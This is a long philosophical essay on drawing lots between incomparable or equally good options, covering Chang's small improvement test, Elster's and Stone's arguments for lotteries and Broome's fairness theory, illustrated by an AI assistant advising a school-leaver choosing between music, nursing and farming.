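# Drawing lots between options that cannot be ranked: the arguments, the evidence and the use by AI systems

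## What incomparable options are and what it means to draw lots

Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Careers are the usual example, though philosophers have also used artists, desserts and conflicting duties. Drawing lots means letting chance select among options, with a coin, a die or a computer's random number. An old proposal is that people may draw lots when reasons cannot settle which option to take. The proposal now also applies to AI systems that people ask for advice, because an assistant that answers in text has to mention one option first even when it has no reason to.

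Suppose a school-leaver asks an AI assistant whether she should train as a musician, train as a nurse or take over the family farm. She plays well enough for a conservatoire and has a place on a nursing course, and her parents would like to retire. Each path is better than the others in some ways, and none seems at least as good as the rest overall. The assistant must still name something first. If it writes "music", it may seem to have ranked music above nursing without a reason. It could draw lots instead, but it is much less clear than it seems that this would avoid an arbitrary ranking.

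In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) calls a choice "hard" when one alternative is better in some relevant respects, the other is better in different ones, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Such options may seem to be simply tied, and philosophers have a test for whether they are.

### The small improvement test

The argument compares only music and nursing, in a single respect, such as how well her life would go by the standards she cares about. It has four steps.

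1. Music is neither better nor worse than nursing.
2. Nursing with a grant of £500 a year is better than nursing without it.
3. Nursing with the grant is still not better than music.
4. So music and nursing are not equally good.

The last step relies on the principle that if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. Nursing with the grant is better than nursing without it, so if music and plain nursing were equally good, nursing with the grant would also be better than music, which contradicts step 3. Adding a spoonful of flour to one of two equally heavy bags makes it heavier than the other, but adding the grant to nursing apparently does not make it better than music.

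*Hard Choices* sets two conditions on the improvement. It has to be large enough to be definite, so if £500 falls within her margin of error, the test should use a larger sum, such as £1,000. It also has to count in the respect fixed in step 1, since otherwise the second comparison would be about something different from the first. The best-known version of the test is Joseph Raz's comparison of a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, but the idea is older. Leonard Savage used related premises in 1954 to tell preference from indifference in people's behaviour, and Ronald de Sousa published a version in 1974. *Hard Choices* also cites empirical work by Messerli and Reuter (2016) which suggests that people do make judgements that fit this pattern.

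Music is incomparable with plain nursing and also with nursing plus the grant, yet nursing plus the grant is better than plain nursing. Incomparability differs in this way from equality, because two things that each equal a third also equal each other. Someone who drew lots among all three options because music is incomparable with the other two might therefore draw plain nursing when they could have had nursing plus the grant. The pool, meaning the set of options that someone admits to a draw, has to leave out any option that is worse than another option in it.

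### Four situations that look alike

Someone who hesitates between options and can give no reason for choosing one may be in any of four situations. The political theorist Jon Elster (1987) distinguishes several of them in *Taming Chance*, where he lists occasions when a person might use a lottery.

Suppose the school-leaver has settled on nursing and is comparing two colleges. One is nearer home, the other has cheaper rooms, and she values the two advantages exactly equally. The colleges are then equally good, and even a tiny grant at one would make it the better choice. Elster's own examples are identical cans of tomato soup and options whose differences offset each other exactly.

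The colleges might instead differ in teaching quality. She could find out which is better by visiting both, but the visits would cost her more in fares and lost wages than she is likely to gain from choosing the better one. It is then sensible not to find out, even though one college is probably better. Elster notes in a footnote that ties strictly belong in this category too, since a person could always break a tie by learning more.

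One option may also be much better than the other without the chooser knowing it. Whether the farm offers her a better life than nursing may depend on debts that neither she nor the assistant has seen. A coin toss would be premature until someone has asked for the accounts and read them.

For someone choosing between music and nursing, the two are incomparable if she knows everything relevant and still neither is better and they are not equally good. More information would not settle the choice, and neither would adding a small grant to one of the options.

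The small improvement test separates equally good options from incomparable ones, but it less reliably separates incomparable options from those whose ranking is unknown. A school-leaver who does not know which career is better will also decline to say that a £500 grant makes nursing better than music. Step 3 requires her to go further and judge that nursing with the grant is *not* better. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether anyone is entitled to that judgement.

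*Hard Choices* gives two arguments that options can be unequal without either being better. In the first, a diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Whipped cream improves the pie, but still neither is tastier, so the two were not equal to begin with. She can't be missing information, because she has the last word on what tastes better to her right now. The second argument is that a decision requires practical certainty, not knowledge. A person walking to work can be certain enough that they switched off the kitchen lights to keep going, and can be just as certain that two options are unequal and neither is better. The dessert case is persuasive, at least to anyone who trusts their own palate. It applies less well to careers, because nobody at eighteen has the last word on how twenty years of nursing will suit her, and Chang accepts that practical certainty gets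 harder to reach as the stakes rise. An assistant that answers the school-leaver will probably face a good deal of ignorance as well as incomparability that no research would remove.

A minority of philosophers, whom Chang (2002) calls epistemicists in *The Possibility of Parity*, hold that one career must be better or the two must be equally good, even if nobody can discover which. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, reach a similar conclusion from language. They argue that for any two things that a word like "good" can compare at all, at least one is at least as good as the other, and that the same rule holds for all comparative expressions. They acknowledge that philosophers, especially ethicists, have widely rejected this rule. Risberg and Carlson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer one set of their arguments, which starts from the premise that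 anything good is better than anything not good. By contrast, Chang (2013) reports in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* that most economists and decision theorists believe that there is no incomparability or that it has little scope.

The philosopher John Broome has done most to develop another view, that "better" is vague. On this view it is neither true nor false that music is better than nursing, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

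If the epistemicists are right, one of the school-leaver's three paths is at least as good as each of the others, and an even draw by the assistant may well give a worse path the same chance as the best.

### How writers use the words

Authors use "incommensurable" and "incomparable" in different senses, so readers can easily misread them. For Chang, "incommensurable" means only that two values lack a common unit of measurement. Choosing between options that are incommensurable in this sense can be easy. No unit measures both apple pie and a lifetime's achievement, but the achievement is plainly better. Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably for two options when neither is better and they are not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in 2025, gives "incommensurable" Raz's meaning and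 reserves "incomparable" for the narrower class of options between which no positive value relation holds.

The narrower class comes from Chang's proposal that two things can compare in a fourth way, "on a par", as well as "better", "worse" and "equally good". For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is the more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be equally creative, yet their creativity can be compared. Chang counts options on a par as comparable, and holds that a person who faces them can commit to one and so create a reason for it.

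From here on, "incomparable" describes any two options when neither is better and they are not equally good, including pairs that Chang would call on a par. "Parity" appears only where an argument depends on the fourth relation. Decision theorists can model incomparable options with a set of value functions (rules that give each option a number) that rank the options differently. Whether two options are incomparable also depends on the respect in which they are compared. Nursing may be better than music for job security but incomparable with it in how well a life goes, so an assistant that calls two careers incomparable tells the user little unless it specifies the respect.

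### Picking, choosing and drawing

Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing in 1977, and most later writers on lotteries rely on that distinction. According to the definition that Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose among options when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", and otherwise they pick. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* (1985) gives the example of a guest who may take only one candy from a bowl of apparently identical ones. The guest would rather have one than none, has no reason to prefer any particular candy, and takes one anyway.

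Picking in this original sense requires indifference, and the school-leaver is not indifferent. Ullmann-Margalit calls decisions like hers "opting" and puts them at the opposite end of the scale. Someone who decides early in life between becoming a concert pianist and becoming a mathematician will come to hold different beliefs and want different things as a result, cannot easily go back, and may keep comparing their life with the one they turned down. Later writers often use "picking" more widely, to mean taking any option without a reason for choosing it over its rivals. In that sense people can pick between incomparable careers, but *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) argues that arbitrary picking seems wrong in hard cases and treats this as one of their defining features.

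Drawing lots differs from picking. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, lists picking and randomising as separate things to do when reasons fail to single out an option, along with deferring and judging. Someone who picks just takes an option, while someone who draws lots has first decided, usually for a reason, to let a device settle the matter. This matters in practice because a pick can have causes that the picker does not notice. Elster gives the example of a medical experimenter who decides which patients get a new treatment and unconsciously favours the healthier ones. Random assignment prevents this. An AI assistant could have a similar bias. If it puts music first because of some regularity in its training text, rather than for a reason, it may do the same for the next thousand school-leavers.

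Drawing lots still involves some picking, because someone must first decide which outcome stands for which option, such as heads for music. Elster points out that a further lottery cannot be the general solution, since its outcomes would need matching too, so someone must eventually pick. With a fair coin this is harmless, because music has the same chance whether it is heads or tails.

### Even and weighted lotteries, and kinds of randomness

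A lottery is even if every member of the pool has the same chance, and weighted if the chances differ. An even draw gives each of the school-leaver's three paths one chance in three. Georgia's land lottery of 1832 was weighted. Elster reports that ordinary citizens had one chance each, while orphans, Revolutionary War veterans and heads of families had two. West German medical schools rated applicants on a points system and made each applicant's chance of admission proportional to their points. Weights need a justification that equal chances may not seem to need. An assistant that gave music a 50% chance and the other two paths 25% each would have to explain why, and the explanation would look a lot like a ranking of the paths.

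Lotteries also differ in where their unpredictability comes from. A truly random device gives each outcome the same probability whatever anybody knows. Elster contrasts this with epistemic randomness, where all outcomes are equally likely as far as the people involved can tell. Thomas Gataker, who wrote a treatise on lots in 1619, imagined two travellers who cannot agree on a road and let the flight of the next bird settle it, or the turn that a stranger riding ahead takes. The bird's flight has natural causes and the stranger is heading somewhere, but neither traveller can foresee or influence the result. People can sometimes influence such events, however. Darius and his rivals agreed that the empire should go to the man whose horse neighed first, and Darius arranged for his horse to meet a mare at the appointed place beforehand. To prevent this, Elster suggests using an event that has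 already happened, so that nobody can influence it, and letting one party name the event while the other decides which outcome means what.

Most draws by software are of the epistemic kind. An ordinary random number generator computes its output from a starting value, so anyone who knew the value and the method could predict the result, but the school-leaver does not know them. That is probably enough for her purposes, provided whoever runs the assistant has no interest in the outcome or cannot influence it.

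Bad mixing is a more common danger than cheating. In the American draft lottery of 1940, which used serial numbers from 1 to 9,000, no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which would happen by chance less than once in 10<sup>40</sup> attempts. It took thousands of draws to make that fault so plain. The school-leaver cannot tell from a single answer beginning with "music" whether it came from a fair draw, which would give that answer a third of the time, or from a fixed habit, which would give it every time. To find out, somebody would have to inspect the procedure or ask the same question many times.

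### What an assistant could randomise

An assistant could use chance at three points in its answer. It could draw the option it recommends, so that one school-leaver in three hears "train as a nurse" and the answer gives no reasons to choose music or the farm. It could draw which options it mentions. With twenty suitable careers and room for two, each career would have a one in ten chance of appearing, and the school-leaver would not learn of the other eighteen unless she asked. Or it could mention all three of her paths and draw only their order. If all six possible orders are equally likely, each path comes first a third of the time.

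These procedures leave her with very different amounts to decide. When the options are listed in random order, she still sees all of them, and chance affects her decision only to the extent that the order influences her. When only a random selection of options is mentioned, she has fewer to consider and may not notice that others were left out. A random recommendation leaves her the least to decide, particularly if she believes it was based on reasoning.

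In all three cases, something other than chance determines which options are in the pool. The school-leaver chose them herself when she named music, nursing and the farm. If she had asked only what to do after school, the assistant would have had to decide which of several hundred occupations to include in the draw.

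## The argument that chance should decide when reasons run out

Most defences of drawing lots start from the idea that a chooser seems to lose nothing by letting chance decide when there is no reason to prefer one option over the others. This is easiest to accept when the options are exactly alike, but the school-leaver's three paths differ.

### Gataker, Neurath and Rescher

Gataker, a seventeenth-century writer on lots, thought it lawful to cast them to discover God's will only where God had expressly commanded it. Elster quotes him as noting that people take care over whom they admit to a draw, which would be pointless if God controlled the result. Gataker accepted lots as an ordinary way to decide who gets what, and his reading of a passage in Augustine gives one reason. During a persecution, some ministers must stay with their congregations while others flee so that the church survives.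 If they draw lots, nobody can accuse those who stay of presumption or those who leave of cowardice, because the outcome is not evidence of their motives.

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, addressed this question in *The Lost Wanderers of Descartes and the Auxiliary Motive* (1913). Descartes had advised travellers lost in a forest to keep walking in one direction, even if they had first chosen it by chance, because they would at least come out somewhere. Neurath thought many decisions are like this, because people seldom know enough to single out one course. Once more thought won't help, they need an "auxiliary motive", such as a coin toss, to act. He used the term "pseudorationalism" for the insistence that insight will always supply the answer.

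Nicholas Rescher's *Choice Without Preference* (1960) is about Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equal bales of hay. Rescher argued that random selection is the reasonable way to choose when the reasons for each option are exactly alike. His solution depends on that symmetry, which the school-leaver's choice lacks. The reasons for music differ from the reasons for nursing, and a small grant would not settle the choice, though an extra handful of hay would settle the donkey's.

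### When a lottery is permitted

Elster's 1987 lectures extend the argument to options that are not symmetrical. He calls the general situation indeterminacy, and it covers options that are equally good, options that seem equally good and are not worth investigating further, and options that are incommensurable. He describes all three for a person choosing alone, but his examples of institutions choosing among people show more clearly how much one must assume in each case.

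Two candidates with the same number of votes are equally good by the only measure that matters, so officials might as well toss a coin. This argument works only if there is an exact measure that everyone accepts, such as votes, or the points the US Army used in 1945 to decide which soldiers went home first.

Job applicants are more often nearly equal than exactly equal. Once an employer has turned away the unqualified, finding out which of the remaining applicants is slightly better may cost more than the employer would gain by hiring that person. Rejected applicants may feel that they had a right to closer scrutiny. Elster replies that they have a right to equal concern and respect, which a draw does not violate. He thinks this reasoning suits choices based on productivity but rarely suits choices based on need, because a difference in need that is large enough to detect is usually worth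 detecting.

Gathering more information does not remove incommensurability. If a hospital allocates treatment by usefulness to society, it has to compare a tax lawyer with a public defender. If it also counts need, it must weigh need against usefulness, and there is generally no reliable way to do so. Elster thinks the Army's points system worked because contribution to the war was easy to count and people agreed that it mattered most. He writes, "When consensus fails, we might as well use a lottery."

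That last step moves from comparisons that nobody can make to comparisons that people dispute. A hospital can face either problem. The school-leaver doesn't need anyone's agreement about her own life, so only a comparison that can't be made can justify a draw for her. Elster allows for such cases when he says that a person may be unable to make the trade-offs between options that differ along several dimensions.

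### When a lottery is required

Elster acknowledges that "might as well" is a weak conclusion. If several patients are equally worthy, a hospital that treats the tallest first seems to wrong nobody either. He replies that lotteries stand out among the countless possible rules because they are simple, mechanical and applicable anywhere. Other rules also have side effects. If a rule rewards something that people can change, they will waste effort changing it. If it rewards something they cannot change, such as height, it may favour people who already have other advantages, since tall people tend to earn more. He therefore concludes that indeterminacy makes a lottery permissible and that, in practice, reason usually prescribes one.

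This conclusion is about institutions. Elster says that when nobody else is trying to anticipate the chooser, a lot is "rarely if ever rationally prescribed, although sometimes rationally allowed." A poker player has to bluff unpredictably because opponents are watching for a pattern. But nobody is trying to predict which career the school-leaver will choose, and there are no rival candidates to game her rule, so she may toss a coin or take whichever path she thought of first.

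Elster mentions one exception in parentheses. A *habit* of drawing lots whenever it is allowed may be rationally required, because it saves the effort of deciding. The habit would save a school-leaver little, since one person makes only a few career choices. But an assistant that answers thousands of such questions needs a standing method for ordering options that it cannot rank, and colleges and employers may well try to influence that method. In both respects, the assistant is more like Elster's institutions than like the school-leaver.

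### The separate argument from incentives

A lottery can also be justified when there is a clear best option. Elster imagines that citizen X is better qualified for office than citizen Y. If X knows about the appointment in advance, others have time to bribe or threaten X, who may then do more harm in office than an unprepared Y. An army might know which young men are fittest and still draw lots, so that nobody injures himself to escape service. A draw also prevents officials from favouring particular candidates and gives candidates no reason to bribe them.

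But a draw also removes incentives that people want to keep. Elster argues that although peer review is costly and unreliable, the pool of applicants would soon change if research councils awarded grants by lot. A family that drew lots for the sole heir would leave that heir no time to learn to run the farm. He therefore thinks that lotteries suit societies with little trust, such as Renaissance Florence, and do more harm than good where officials are reasonably public-spirited.

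When an AI assistant draws lots, the effect on incentives depends on which options it includes. If it listed nursing colleges in random order, no college would gain from paying for first place or from writing its web pages to attract the assistant's attention. Colleges would still have a reason to improve if the assistant first excluded the poor ones, but not if it included every college regardless of quality.

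### The custody case

Elster's most developed example is a custody dispute between divorcing parents. In most Western countries the law requires courts to decide in the child's best interest, which usually means deciding which parent is fitter. Elster believes that neglect, abuse or psychiatric illness makes one parent clearly unfit in a small number of cases, but that otherwise the question mostly has no determinate answer, which alone would permit a coin toss.

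His stronger argument grants that a court could find the fitter parent if it looked hard enough. The trouble is that contested proceedings usually make the parents more hostile, and the child suffers for it. A simple calculation shows when the search is worth making. Suppose that the child would be better off with one parent by an amount *D*, that the court identifies this parent with probability *p*, and that the proceedings harm the child by an amount *C*. A coin selects the better parent half the time, so the proceedings benefit the child only if

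(*p* − ½) × *D* > *C*.

If courts choose the better parent 70% of the time, a coin toss is better for the child once the proceedings do more harm than a fifth of *D*, the difference between the parents. Where one parent is abusive, *D* is very large and the search for the better parent is clearly worthwhile, which fits the exception that Elster makes.

Elster quotes a critic who calls the proposal callous and an evasion of responsibility. But if a court's duty is to the child, a search that harms the child more than it helps does not seem to fulfil that duty. Elster's point about incentives seems more serious. A parent who expects a coin toss gains no advantage in court from years of caring for the child.

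Elster told Guénard and Landemore (2008), in *When the lottery is fairer than rational choice*, that when he defended the idea on a Chicago radio programme, a man rang in to say that he and his wife had applied to adopt and been turned down by lot. The man said they were happier than if someone had judged their parenting inadequate. This is one anecdote, and Elster accepted his interviewers' suggestion that losing a child one already has would feel much worse. In the lectures he had rejected sparing losers' self-respect as a reason to *introduce* a lottery. He argued that if a teacher marked down one A paper in ten at random so that a B would hurt less, some students with Bs would insist on their correct grades. Losers can take comfort from a draw only if there was some other reason to hold it.

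The school-leaver's search for reasons is much less harmful than a custody battle. A week on a hospital ward would be little trouble and might teach her a good deal, and *D* could be large if one of the paths would make her miserable. The custody argument therefore doesn't justify an assistant in skipping questions it could ask her. It applies only once further searching is likely to do more harm than good, for instance if she is about to lose her place on the nursing course because she cannot stop comparing her options.

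### Honesty and Dr Johnson

Elster ends his lectures with a different argument, that the "basic reason for using lotteries to make decisions is honesty," because some decisions will be arbitrary however hard people try to base them on reasons. He quotes a 1766 letter in which Samuel Johnson warned James Boswell against spending too much of a short life deliberating how to spend it. Johnson thought such deliberation must end by chance, because nobody can prefer one way of life to another on good grounds without "faculties which it has not pleased our Creator to give to us."

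Johnson's remark fits the school-leaver well, but it describes a lack of *faculties*. A wiser being might be able to rank the lives, so his letter supports the view that people are ignorant about such choices at least as well as it supports incomparability. Honesty does not require a draw either, because an assistant can say that it has no reason to put music before nursing and then list them in any order. An assistant that drew "nursing" at random and presented it as considered advice would be less honest than one that listed the options in an arbitrary order and said so.

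### Stone's sanitizing effect

In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, the political theorist Peter Stone (2010) examines Elster's arguments from indeterminacy, fairness and incentives. He concludes that each appeals to what he calls the sanitizing effect of a lottery, which produces a decision without using any reasons, good or bad. When the good reasons leave a choice open, only a bad reason could settle it, and a draw keeps bad reasons out. A bribe is a bad reason too, so a draw removes the incentive to offer one. The fairness argument is similar, because someone who draws lots among people with equal claims cannot favour a friend.

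Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) generalises this into a "lottery principle" that lotteries make sense to the extent that it is important to keep reasons out of a decision. In a review of the book, Adrian Vermeule (2012) distinguishes two uses of lotteries that the principle covers. A lottery can break a tie, when there are no reasons left to exclude. It can also be a precaution, when good and bad reasons are both present and the bad ones are the greater danger. Stone defends the selection of officials by lot in classical Athens as a precaution.

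Stone argued that a person can have reasons for excluding reasons without contradiction, in a comment on Conall Boyle's *Sanitization, Arrationality or should it be called Super-Humanity?* (2012), a blog post about Stone's theory. A person can have good second-order reasons, which concern how to decide, for shutting out first-order reasons, which favor one option over another. He added that a lottery shuts out reasons whether or not the decider acknowledges them, so a draw would also override an assistant's unnoticed habit of naming music first.

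The custody case is a good test of whether Stone's reduction works. Elster's strongest argument for tossing a coin in custody cases is that it is fast. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, call it a "weak" use of a lottery to draw lots just because it is quick and cheap, and compare this to using a knife as a paperweight. In a "strong" use, excluding reasons itself does some good. By that standard custody looks like a weak use, since a rule that always favoured the older parent would be just as fast. A defender of Stone could answer that litigation is slow because it invites the parents to produce reasons against each other, whereas a coin gives them nothing to argue about. That seems right, but the older-parent rule would stop the arguing too. Its faults are that it systematically favours older parents and that everyone can predict the result.

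Vermeule thinks Stone neglects another case, in which people disagree about what counts as a good reason. People who would allocate by need and people who would allocate by merit may both accept a lottery as their second choice. The school-leaver's parents might say that loyalty to the farm should count, while her music teacher might say it should not. An assistant that presented the farm first could seem to side with the parents. A random order might be acceptable to everyone, including those who don't believe the paths are incomparable.

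### The just lottery rule and the school-leaver

Stone makes a stronger claim about justice. Under his "just lottery rule", which Vermeule quotes, an agent who meets certain conditions *must* use a fair lottery. The table compares those conditions with the school-leaver's choice.

| Condition | Meaning | The school-leaver's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Indeterminacy | The relevant reasons do not settle who gets the good | Holds if her paths are incomparable |
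| An agent must allocate | Somebody has a good to hand out and has to do so | Fails: she has to choose, but she hands nothing out |
| Scarce good | There is too little for everyone who has a claim | Holds only by analogy: she has one working life |
| Homogeneous good | Every unit is the same | Has no clear application |
| Lumpy good | Nobody can divide it without spoiling it | Holds in part: a nurse can play in an orchestra at weekends |
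| Several parties with like claims | Each has the same kind of claim, equally strong | Fails: she is the only party |

The rule gets its moral force from fairness between people with claims, which is not at stake in the school-leaver's choice. In *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, Stone (2009) explains that force with three conditions on a just allocation: an efficient outcome, a fair outcome and fair treatment. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one dose of medicine. Whichever of them gets it, the outcome is efficient because the dose works, and fair because nobody has a stronger claim. But a doctor who simply gave it to the patient she liked better would still have treated the other unfairly. Music and farming have no claims, so the school-leaver cannot treat them unfairly by preferring nursing. John Broome's theory of fairness also rests on claims, so it faces the same difficulty.

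The rule fits some neighbouring cases better. Stone (2008), in *On Fair Lotteries*, recalls that James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide whose name would come first on a paper about DNA that they were submitting to *Nature*. Only one name could come first, and the two men had similar claims to the place. If the school-leaver asks for nursing colleges and three suit her equally well, the colleges also stand to gain from being listed first. An assistant might owe the colleges an even draw, if they have any claim on it at all, without owing anything to nursing as such.

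Only the wider lottery principle still applies to the school-leaver, mainly as a precaution. She doesn't need protection from her own reasons, but she may need it from the adviser's, because she cannot inspect them. A company might pay to have its training scheme named first, or an assistant might repeat whichever career came up most often in its training text. A random order stops either influence from deciding which path she reads about first.

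The protection covers only part of the answer. A commenter on Boyle's post objected that somebody still has to set the possible results of a lottery and their weights. A sponsor who cannot buy first place can try to buy a place in the pool. According to a passage from Stone's book, quoted in a review on the blog *Equality by Lot*, a lottery can also sanitize only the stages of a decision before the result is known. After the draw puts farming first, the assistant can still favor music by giving farming two dull sentences and music a warm paragraph.

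### Good reasons that a draw would keep out

A draw excludes good reasons as thoroughly as bad ones. Stone accepts this and, as Vermeule reports, he thinks it depends on the circumstances whether excluding the bad reasons is worth losing the good ones. For the school-leaver, whose options are incomparable, reasons have "run out" only in the sense that they do not settle the choice. She still has plenty of them, and a bare recommendation to train as a nurse would leave them all out. If the assistant draws lots only for the order in which it lists the paths, it can still set out the reasons for each.

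Drawing lots is a much worse choice when the options can be ranked but the ranking isn't yet known, as may be the case until someone has read the farm's accounts. Stone argued in The Irish Times' *Unthinkable* that people who dismiss lotteries can lack imagination, because they assume that a good reason for distinguishing the options must exist even though nobody has found it. That is a fair answer to someone who would keep searching forever, but it doesn't justify an assistant drawing lots before it has asked any questions.

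In *Against tiebreaking arguments in priority setting*, Jølstad and Gustavsson (2023) oppose using lesser considerations to break ties in health care. They hold that anything valuable belongs among the main criteria and that a lottery should settle whatever ties remain. By the same reasoning, if a shortage of nurses in hospitals matters to the school-leaver, it should already have counted when she compared the paths. Adding it afterwards would probably not break the deadlock anyway, since incomparable options can remain incomparable after a small improvement to one of them.

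### Whether alphabetical order would do as well

If the aim is only to keep reasons out of the ordering, an assistant could list the options alphabetically (farming, music, nursing) instead of randomly. The school-leaver could see that rule in the list, but she couldn't tell from a single random list whether it was random. This is a good objection to random ordering when there is one reader and one answer.

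Alphabetical order is less neutral over many answers. Farming would come before music and nursing for every school-leaver who asked in English, and if people tend to favour what they read first, farming would gain each time. In German, nursing (*Krankenpflege*) would come first. The assistant's wording could also change the order, since "agriculture" sorts before "music" and "taking over the farm" sorts after "nursing". Elster's lectures describe how officials in Atlantic City sorted potential jurors by the fifth letter of their surnames. The letter had nothing to do with fitness to serve, but some panels had large numbers of Jewish names, such as Wiseman and Feldman, and others had large numbers of Italian ones.

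If a procedure's outcome is predictable, reasons can also influence the choice of procedure. Someone who knows that alphabetical order favours farming can choose it for that reason. Elster makes a similar point about a class of twenty pupils, ten of whom will receive some good. A teacher matches the alphabetical register to a sequence of ones and zeros that has no visible pattern, but the pupils could still suspect favouritism unless the teacher had also chosen that sequence at random. Stone's definition of a lottery rules this out because it requires the outcome to be unpredictable on the information available.

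Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, likewise prefers an artificial lottery to a "natural" one, where chance circumstances determine the outcome, if people suspect that the natural one is biased. The order in which a language model happens to list careers is a natural lottery, and there is good reason to suspect it of bias. Alphabetical order is better if the school-leaver names the options herself, since the assistant then doesn't influence the labels. If the assistant names them, a random order is safer.

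## The argument from fairness, and whether options can have claims

Elster and Stone recommend a draw when reasons fail to settle a choice, or when bad reasons might settle it. John Broome defends lotteries on grounds of fairness in *Selecting People Randomly* (1984) and *Fairness* (1990). Suppose an expert knows everything about two equally ill patients and has one kidney to give. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, Broome thinks that even this expert would hold a lottery if she understood fairness, because she owes something to both patients and can give it to only one.

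### Claims and other reasons

In Broome's terms, a person has a claim to a good when the reason for giving it to them is a duty owed to them. Other reasons can be just as weighty without being claims. Elster mentions that in the Second World War scarce penicillin went to soldiers with venereal disease, who could soon fight again, rather than to soldiers wounded in battle. Both groups were ill and so had claims to the drug. The army's shortage of fit men was a further reason to treat the first group, but it was not a duty owed to them.

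Broome lists needs, rights and debts of gratitude among the sources of claims, but doesn't offer a complete theory of where claims come from. Need alone doesn't always create a claim. Piller might need an onion for his dinner, but hardly anyone owes him one, except perhaps a neighbour he has helped before.

Broome holds that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. It is entirely comparative, so a hospital that gives equally ill patients equal amounts of a drug treats them with perfect fairness, even if it gives them none. The hospital should still treat them, but Broome derives that from a separate requirement to satisfy claims, which belongs to morality in general, not to fairness.

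Some philosophers find Broome's theory of fairness too comparative. In *Fairness, Benefiting by Lottery and the Chancy Satisfaction of Moral Claims*, Vong (2015) assumes that it is less fair to give no claimant any chance of the good than to guarantee it to all of them. Piller defends Broome by imagining that he marks all his students' essays by throwing dice. The students could complain that he ignored their work, but not that he treated some of them worse than others. The dispute is partly about the word "fair", but it also shows a limit of the theory for anyone giving advice. An assistant that named no nursing colleges would count as perfectly fair to the colleges but would be no use to the school-leaver.

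### Why a draw is only second best

With one kidney and two equal claims, the hospital can waste the kidney, give it to one patient outright or draw lots. Let *B* be the benefit of a transplant, *U* the unfairness of one patient having the kidney while the other goes without, and *F* the fairness that comes from giving both an equal chance. If wasting the kidney scores zero, then

- giving it outright scores *B* − *U*
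- drawing lots scores *B* − *U* + *F*.

A draw is better than giving the kidney outright whenever *F* is above zero. It is better than wasting the kidney only if *B* + *F* is greater than *U*. Broome thinks each case needs judgement and offers no such formula, but his argument has the same two parts. Fairness favours the draw over giving the kidney outright, and the overall good favours the draw over wasting it.

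With a kidney, *B* is so large that wasting it would be absurd. In Piller's example of the opposite case, two children want different outings on a Sunday afternoon, and each would rather stay at home than see the other win a coin toss. Broome's theory gives their preference some justification.

The overall good can also count against a draw. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, discusses a case where a rescuer can save either one person or five others, all with equal claims. Tossing a coin is fairest on Broome's theory, since it gives each of the six a half chance of being saved. But the coin saves three people on average, while choosing the five saves five, so the rescuer has to decide whether the extra fairness is worth two lives, and Broome's theory of fairness doesn't imply that it is.

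Broome extends the argument to unequal claims. If two equally hungry people should each have a 50% chance of getting some food, Broome finds it implausible that one of them should have no chance after becoming very slightly less hungry. A weighted lottery gives the person with the stronger claim a better chance without simply overriding the weaker claim. Stone's just lottery rule covers only claims of equal strength.

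### Ten kidneys for twenty patients

Broome suggested weighted lotteries in the discussion after Elster's 1987 lectures, and Elster tested the idea on an example. A hospital has ten kidneys. Ten old patients would each live five years with a transplant, and ten young patients would each live twenty. If expected years measure need, each young patient's claim is four times as strong. Let *p* be an old patient's chance. The chances have to add up to ten kidneys, so

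10*p* + 10 × 4*p* = 10.

Each old patient therefore has one chance in five and each young patient four in five.

An ordinary draw with these chances could still, by bad luck, give most of the kidneys to old patients. Elster proposes a stratified draw, which selects two of the old patients and eight of the young. Everyone's chance stays the same, but the number chosen from each group no longer depends on luck. The ten recipients would gain 170 years of life in total, compared with 200 if all the kidneys went to young patients and 125 on average if the hospital held an even draw among all twenty.

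Elster tentatively rejects the result, in which two old patients get kidneys instead of two young ones who, by assumption, need them much more. Once a hospital has decided to allocate kidneys by need, he thinks it perverse to use a procedure that passes over some of the neediest, and he expects that the young patients who miss out would find it "monstrously unjust".

A defender of Broome might question the 4:1 ratio. Piller points out that the theory doesn't settle what people have a claim to. If they have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young patients' claims are stronger, but if ill people simply have a claim to treatment, all twenty claims are equal and everyone should have a half chance.

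Piller also denies that Broome must favour a weighted lottery when claims are very unequal. Suppose that two people's claims would justify chances of 51% and 49%. Giving the good to the first person outright takes a 49% chance away from the second and prevents only a slightly less fair result, so Piller would hold the lottery. If the chances would be 90% and 10%, giving the good outright takes away only a 10% chance and prevents a very unfair result, so he would not hold one. Brad Hooker had objected that Broome would give a man who needs a medicine to save his little finger a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting it instead of someone who needs it to stay alive. On Piller's reading, Broome can agree that this would be wrong, and in *Fairness* Broome does recommend lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal".

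The kidney patients fall somewhere between Piller's two cases, so under Broome's theory the hospital has to judge for itself which unfairness is worse. This flexibility makes the theory harder to refute but less useful to a hospital deciding what to do.

### Whether a chance is worth anything

Lazenby accepts that entering someone's claim in a lottery does something for that claim, but argues that this matters only when the options are equally fair in outcome. On that view the ten young patients should presumably get the ten kidneys, and the hospital would draw lots only if there were an eleventh young patient. Broome had already replied in 1984 that if lotteries were right only for exactly equal claims, the tiniest difference between two claims would outweigh all the fairness a lottery provides, and fairness seems too important for that. Piller finds this persuasive but admits that it begs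 the question against anyone who thinks a lottery between slightly unequal claims isn't fair.

Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, doubts that there is a duty to hold a lottery even when claims are exactly equal. A rescuer who can save only one of two people may use a coin if it helps her decide, but Henning sees no convincing reason why she must. He mainly argues against the idea that a chance of getting a good is a "surrogate satisfaction" (Broome's phrase) of the claim to it.

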